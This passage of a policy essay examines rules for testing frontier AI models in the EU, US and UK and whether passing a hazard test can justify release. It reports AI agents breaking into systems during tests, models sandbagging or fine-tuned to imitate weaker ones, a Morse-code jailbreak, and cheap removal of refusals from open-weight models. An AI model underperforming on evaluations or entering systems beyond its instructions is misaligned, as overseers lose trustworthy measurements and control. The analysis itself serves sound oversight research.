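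The table sets out the main rules. The entries for the European Union, California and New York give the terms as enacted.

| Rule | What it covers | Who tests | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including CBRN and cyber attacks | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Before release and afterwards | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
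| US Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models qualify | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None (voluntary) |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses and publishes | Developer, which must disclose its use of outside evaluators | Report due by the time of release | Up to $1 million per violation |
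| New York's RAISE Act | Severe harms, under a safety plan the developer publishes | Developer | From January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Whether models work as intended and stay out of systems they should not enter | Internal team and outside auditor | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None (voluntary) |
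| UK agreements with developers | Chosen by UK AISI, including CBRN and cyber abilities | UK AISI | Often before release | None (voluntary) |

The EU AI Act comes closest to legally requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds.

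The act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. McCaslin and colleagues call tests for dangerous capabilities a key component of the code. Companies that sign also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements.

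California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but this has little force if the framework contains few commitments. New York's law takes a similar approach.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so Britain relies on developers to cooperate. UK AISI was able to report on Astra and Mythos because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access.

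### The June order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The testing provisions don't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

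A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This is an early, restricted release, and the public may get the model later. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

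Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that officials considered the framework complete by the early August deadline. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) then reported that only selected companies would see the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

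The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unreleased on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, UK AISI could lose early access to the American models it tests in most of its published work. UK AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards off, which suggests that at least some sharing has continued.

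There is a strong case for keeping the test questions secret, but a weaker one for the general criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors, and NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the government agencies that sponsor them.

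### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord followed break-ins that summer by AI agents undergoing tests, and it deals mainly with models that act outside their instructions. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An auditor could confirm that a model obeys its operator without testing whether it would help that operator make a weapon.

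CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on December 3 and announced deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

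The companies will hire the auditors themselves. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the results. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said the government was considering ways to verify safety claims independently. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

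### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. The bill is before two House committees, and developers do not have to follow it. MeriTalk describes its terms.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for covered models. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after a substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

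The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Sixty days is enough for benchmarks, expert questioning and runs on a cyber range, but not for a new laboratory trial like Active Site's, where the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would go well beyond the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities and lets developers choose whether to take part.

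Its prospects are uncertain. The current Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a bill that Trump opposed would need substantial Republican support.

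### The condition of CAISSI and UK AISI

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but the US government's civilian testing centre, CAISI, has a smaller budget than its British counterpart, UK AISI. CAISI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one eighth of UK AISI's budget. That implies about $80 million a year for UK AISI.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, who already ran the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, then became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

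Soon after Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt, but the centre had not resumed publication by November 8. It has still done some public work, partnering with Scale on the DualChem benchmark, which Scale released in October.

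Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration might alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether politics has affected its findings.

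Strengthening the centre has some support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. OpenAI has also asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. However, the June order and Gottheimer's bill both give the central role in judging models to the NSA, a much larger agency that has far more experience with secrecy than with publishing its methods.

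UK AISI is in a better position because it can afford to build elaborate cyber ranges and still publishes its findings, including an embarrassing account of its own July incident. But it depends on foreign companies for access to their models and has no power to delay a release if it finds something dangerous.

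## Whether a test result can carry a legal rule

The main laws now in force require developers to test or to report, but they don't set a passing score. Companies and governments nevertheless already rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A regulator who went a step further and permitted a release because the model had passed would be relying on an argument with five premises:

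1. If testers did not see a dangerous capability, the model does not have it.
2. Weaker forms of a dangerous capability appear before the full one, early enough for someone to act.
3. The model that people will use is the model that the testers examined.
4. The testers have nothing to gain from a particular result.
5. The score means the same thing once permission to release depends on it.

### What the testers did not see

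*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the first premise into three assumptions: the testers have thought of every way to misuse the model, they have drawn out its best performance, and each test task is something a model has to be able to do before it can do the dangerous thing. The third is easy to get wrong, because a model that can't find errors in a laboratory protocol may still help someone who has looked up a correct one.

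There is good evidence that testers miss things, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws showed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release. It concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might gain the missing skill from material a user supplies.

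The best reply is that testers only need to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They are more likely to manage this when the attacker is a lone amateur using a closed model than when it is a state. But the reply weakens over time, because attackers can later use the same model with newer software. A legal approval would therefore have to specify the type of attacker it covers and expire after a fixed period.

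### Whether warning signs come first

Regulators need the second premise if they test only at intervals, or if a model could do harm before its release, for example because someone steals it. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this premise could fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the gap between tests, or the same improvement may produce both at once. A breakthrough, including a better way of getting performance out of existing models, could also make the usual sequence irrelevant. Forecasters have no track record, and a dangerous model may appear before developers have built enough generations of models for forecasters to establish one.

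In cyber security, models progressed from puzzles to hardened networks in roughly the order the premise predicts, but they reached hardened networks sooner than UK AISI had forecast. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, a thorough test of the finished model could catch, before release, even a capability that emerged suddenly. Warning signs therefore matter little to a law that requires a new test of every model, but a law that exempts a model because it resembles an earlier, safe one depends heavily on them. So does any rule meant to protect against theft during development.

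### Whether people use the model that was tested

Developers change their models after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Approval of the earlier version would have provided no evidence about the update.

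Giving a model new tools can matter as much as training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that web browsing substantially improved OpenAI models' results on biological risk tests. If testers examine a model without a search tool and the developer later adds one, the test no longer covers everything customers can do with the model.

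One solution is to repeat the tests after any material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) would require. But someone has to decide which changes are material, and a developer in a hurry will be inclined to decide that its own are not. Rerunning a cheap benchmark regularly on the public service would avoid that judgement. It would also catch unannounced changes like the ones that moved models' scores on the BioTIER refusal benchmark between May and July 2026.

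For closed models, then, a regulator can make the third premise hold with modest effort. Customers may still connect a model to tools that the testers never considered, but the developer can at least watch for misuse and withdraw the model.

### Testers with a stake in the result

Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would go against its interests. Outside experts may be more willing to recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it. Ren and colleagues interviewed Chinese testers, who described managers stopping attacks that were too successful.

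Government testers have interests too, and critics of CAISI fear that the White House will influence its findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and that the public has a right to hear the reasons for the government's decisions.

Defenders of company testing can point to developers that acted on unwelcome results. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release, and Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. These cases show that a company's stake in a test result doesn't always determine the result. But a law has to work even when a company would rather not act on what it finds.

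No tester is completely disinterested, so balancing the interests is probably more useful than looking for someone who has none. A regulator could choose the testers itself and pay them out of a fee on developers. It could also pay a bonus for each confirmed hazard, so that at least one party profits from finding hazards. Because the bonus would encourage exaggerated findings, a second team would have to confirm them.

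### When the score becomes the target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a hazard test with a passing mark would give them a reason to want low ones, and the easiest way to lower a score may leave the dangerous ability intact. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) quotes a finding by van der Weij and colleagues (2025) that developers can fine-tune a model to approximately imitate the capabilities of a weaker one. GPT-6 Astra can also underperform on hazard questions when told to. There seems to be no public case of a developer doing this to pass a hazard test, but developers have had less reason to try without a legal passing mark.

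A developer could also pass by luck, without cheating. Suppose a model is slightly too capable to pass, but has a 20% chance of scoring below the limit on any one attempt. If the developer submits five slightly different versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. A rule would have to count every attempt, including private ones.

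Developers could also game a rule through their choice of test. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares widely used benchmarks with the capabilities that European rules address. In the six benchmarks it breaks down, it counts only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive cyber skills. If a law required only "benchmark results", a developer could comply with tests that barely cover the hazard.

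Regulators can respond by keeping questions secret, replacing them often and testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers, which restored hidden abilities in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues. These measures would help a great deal, but outsiders can't check a secret test, so they have to rely more on the testers' independence.

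### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues say that using red-teaming as an answer to every possible concern about AI is security theatre, meaning that it reassures people without protecting them. All six exercises they studied found problematic or risky behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. It was often unclear what the developer had fixed, or whether the fix had worked. They warn that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", with companies announcing that an exercise took place but saying little about the results. When NIST asked for comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted clearer guidance on what it involves.

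The release of all six models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer that repairs a flaw may have no reason to withhold the model. All six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and much of the testing concerned offensive output. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that, in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Since then, expert testing has contributed to stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

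The criticism that red-teaming is theatre applies more to a law that only requires companies to do some red-teaming than to red-teaming itself. A regulator could guard against this by asking the developer to write down beforehand which findings would delay the release. Reed and colleagues found no such statement in any of the three company reports they examined.

### An open-weight model that strangers modify

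Suppose a new model passes every test, a regulator approves it, and the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters). Within a week, other people train it to stop refusing harmful requests, train it further in biology, give it a search tool, and share the result. Dangerous users would then have no reason to run the version the regulator approved.

RAND found that removing refusals takes few resources. Developers have tried to make models resist such changes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the protection. The best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so these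 methods can only increase the resources needed to do so.

OpenAI tried to anticipate how outsiders might modify its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for harmful use before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify the model but not build one like it. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then improved one version's use of a web browser and trained it on biology data, and trained another version on hacking puzzles.

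The version intended for release scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the modification, the model scored above the human experts, so an approval based on the zero would have been worthless. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with training aimed at that skill. It also scored lower on most of the biology tests than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers accepted that the modified model was also below High, and OpenAI released the weights.

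This approach replaces the third premise with a better one, namely that no version a plausible attacker could make would cross the threshold. But it relies more heavily on the first premise. With open weights, testers lose their advantage over attackers, who can keep trying for years with better tools. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says it is unclear how to estimate such worst cases rigorously. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself and had a stake in the result, since it wanted to release the model.

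If the estimate turns out to be wrong after a model's weights have been released, the developer cannot recall the model. OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

Tse and colleagues draw stricter conclusions. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. They want developers to judge the whole range of versions others might make, and to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They accept that modifying the largest models takes expertise and computing power, but a skilled team can do the work once and share the result, and ordinary users then need little skill.

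They also recommend releasing some models in stages, and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test it, then widened access, and published the weights last. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a browser in 50 of 410 runs, nearly as many as Claude Mythos with 56, and that its refusal rate fell to 6% once Anthropic had removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells only closed models, so independent testers should confirm the figures. Staged release only gives a developer time to find problems, and doesn't limit what people can do with the model after the last stage.

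Removing hazardous material before training may have a longer-lasting effect, since nobody can simply restore an ability the model never learned. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological hazards. Wallace and colleagues, however, roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections used to train gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its biology scores. The results may differ because halving a collection is much milder than removing it. Even a well-filtered model can use hazardous information that a user supplies.

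A regulator should therefore give no weight to a clean result on the unmodified version of an open-weight model. It can reasonably ask for tests of deliberately modified versions, with a margin for better tools in future. If the results are unclear, there is good reason to keep the weights private for now, because release cannot be undone. That policy would hold back some harmless models, which is a real drawback. Researchers use open weights to study how models work, and hospitals or companies can run such models without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

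### The case for compulsory tests

None of these objections is a reason to stop testing. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run the tests even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, because the results can still be informative. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that when a release can't be reversed, every precaution before it matters more. Requiring the tests also helps careful developers, who would otherwise lose weeks to competitors that skip them.

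Supporters can compare the tests with car crash tests, as the Associated Press does. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, measures what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. These tests don't reproduce every accident, but hardly anyone would sell untested cars for that reason. An imperfect test can still expose bad designs, and published results give manufacturers a reason to improve.

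But an AI model differs from a car in ways that matter for the law. Attackers look for whatever the AI testers overlooked, while nobody is trying to defeat the car in a crash test. The cars a manufacturer sells are built like the one tested, and it can recall them if a fault appears. Officials can also check crash tests against many real accidents every year, but large biological attacks are too rare to check AI tests against.

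Publishing the test also affects cars and AI models differently. Preparing for a known crash test usually makes a car stronger, but an AI developer that prepares for known questions may produce a model that does badly on those questions and is still dangerous.

The comparison works best for cyber attacks on closed models, because such attacks are frequent enough to study, testers can watch a model carry one out, and the developer can change the model afterwards. It works worst for biological hazards from open-weight models. A legislature could reasonably make cyber tests compulsory first, though biology may deserve priority because the possible harm is greater.

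### What could replace a passing score

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about forecasts of future ones. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the experts found the justifications inadequate. The developer would still need to run tests and provide evidence that the tasks were relevant and the elicitation adequate.

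Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. A regulator applying their proposal would therefore have to either halt the most advanced models or accept weak written justifications. A narrower version seems workable. They think the three assumptions about existing models may be justifiable for human misuse, so a law could begin with those and require a separate justification for each kind of attacker.

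Another option is to let test results create duties but never certify safety. If a model showed a dangerous ability, the developer would have to add safeguards, tighten security or delay the release. A clean result would change nothing, and the developer would remain responsible for harm it could have foreseen. This approach makes sense because finding a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than failing to find one. But it gives developers a reason to prefer weak tests, since a result can only add to their obligations. The regulator would have to specify how hard testers must try, or appoint the testers itself. It would also have to require basic safeguards for all highly capable models, so that those with undetected hazards still had some protection.

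A safety case draws on more evidence than a test score alone. Schuett and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific setting. They recommend one for each of the most capable models before release. A developer might admit that its model has a dangerous ability but argue that filters, checks on users and good security keep the danger acceptable. The developer would then need tests showing that the filters work and that the model is hard to steal.

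Safety cases don't remove the need for the five premises, and Barnett and Thiergart observe that such arguments often rest on the first two. But a reviewer can at least see from a written case which premise supports which conclusion. Safety cases suit closed models better, because the developer of an open-weight model can't name a specific setting where it will be used and would have to argue that it is safe wherever anyone uses it.

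Independent audits address the problem that testers may have a stake in the results. Auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, counted every attempt and acted on the results. They need complete records from the developer and enough access to repeat some of the tests. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and the model's internal states, because attackers will have them too. An audit is of little use if the company can restrict the auditor's access or dismiss the auditor, as AI companies can now do with outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the Associated Press that the government's role becomes unclear if companies rely on internal teams and hired evaluators.

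Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed. A company that hosts a closed model can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and patch weaknesses. It still needs tests to decide which requests to look for, and red teams to check whether the monitoring detects them. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues suggest tracing modified versions through hidden marks and watching the public sites that host them. They acknowledge that these methods miss much private use.

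Controls outside AI depend least on any of the premises. RAND (2026) sets out a strategy of nine measures against pandemic-scale biological attacks, on the assumption that an attacker might get around any one of them. The strategy includes screening DNA orders, which works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, a modified open-weight one or a textbook, and the supplier doesn't need to know which to refuse an order.

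Screening can't stop someone who already has the material or finds a supplier that doesn't check, and it doesn't protect against cyber attacks. Models may also help people evade screening, which RAND treats as a separate kind of risk. Testing is useful here because when a model gets a disguised order past a supplier's software, as in ABC-Bench, the supplier can fix the software. The fix blocks that method for every customer, including those using models no regulator has tested.
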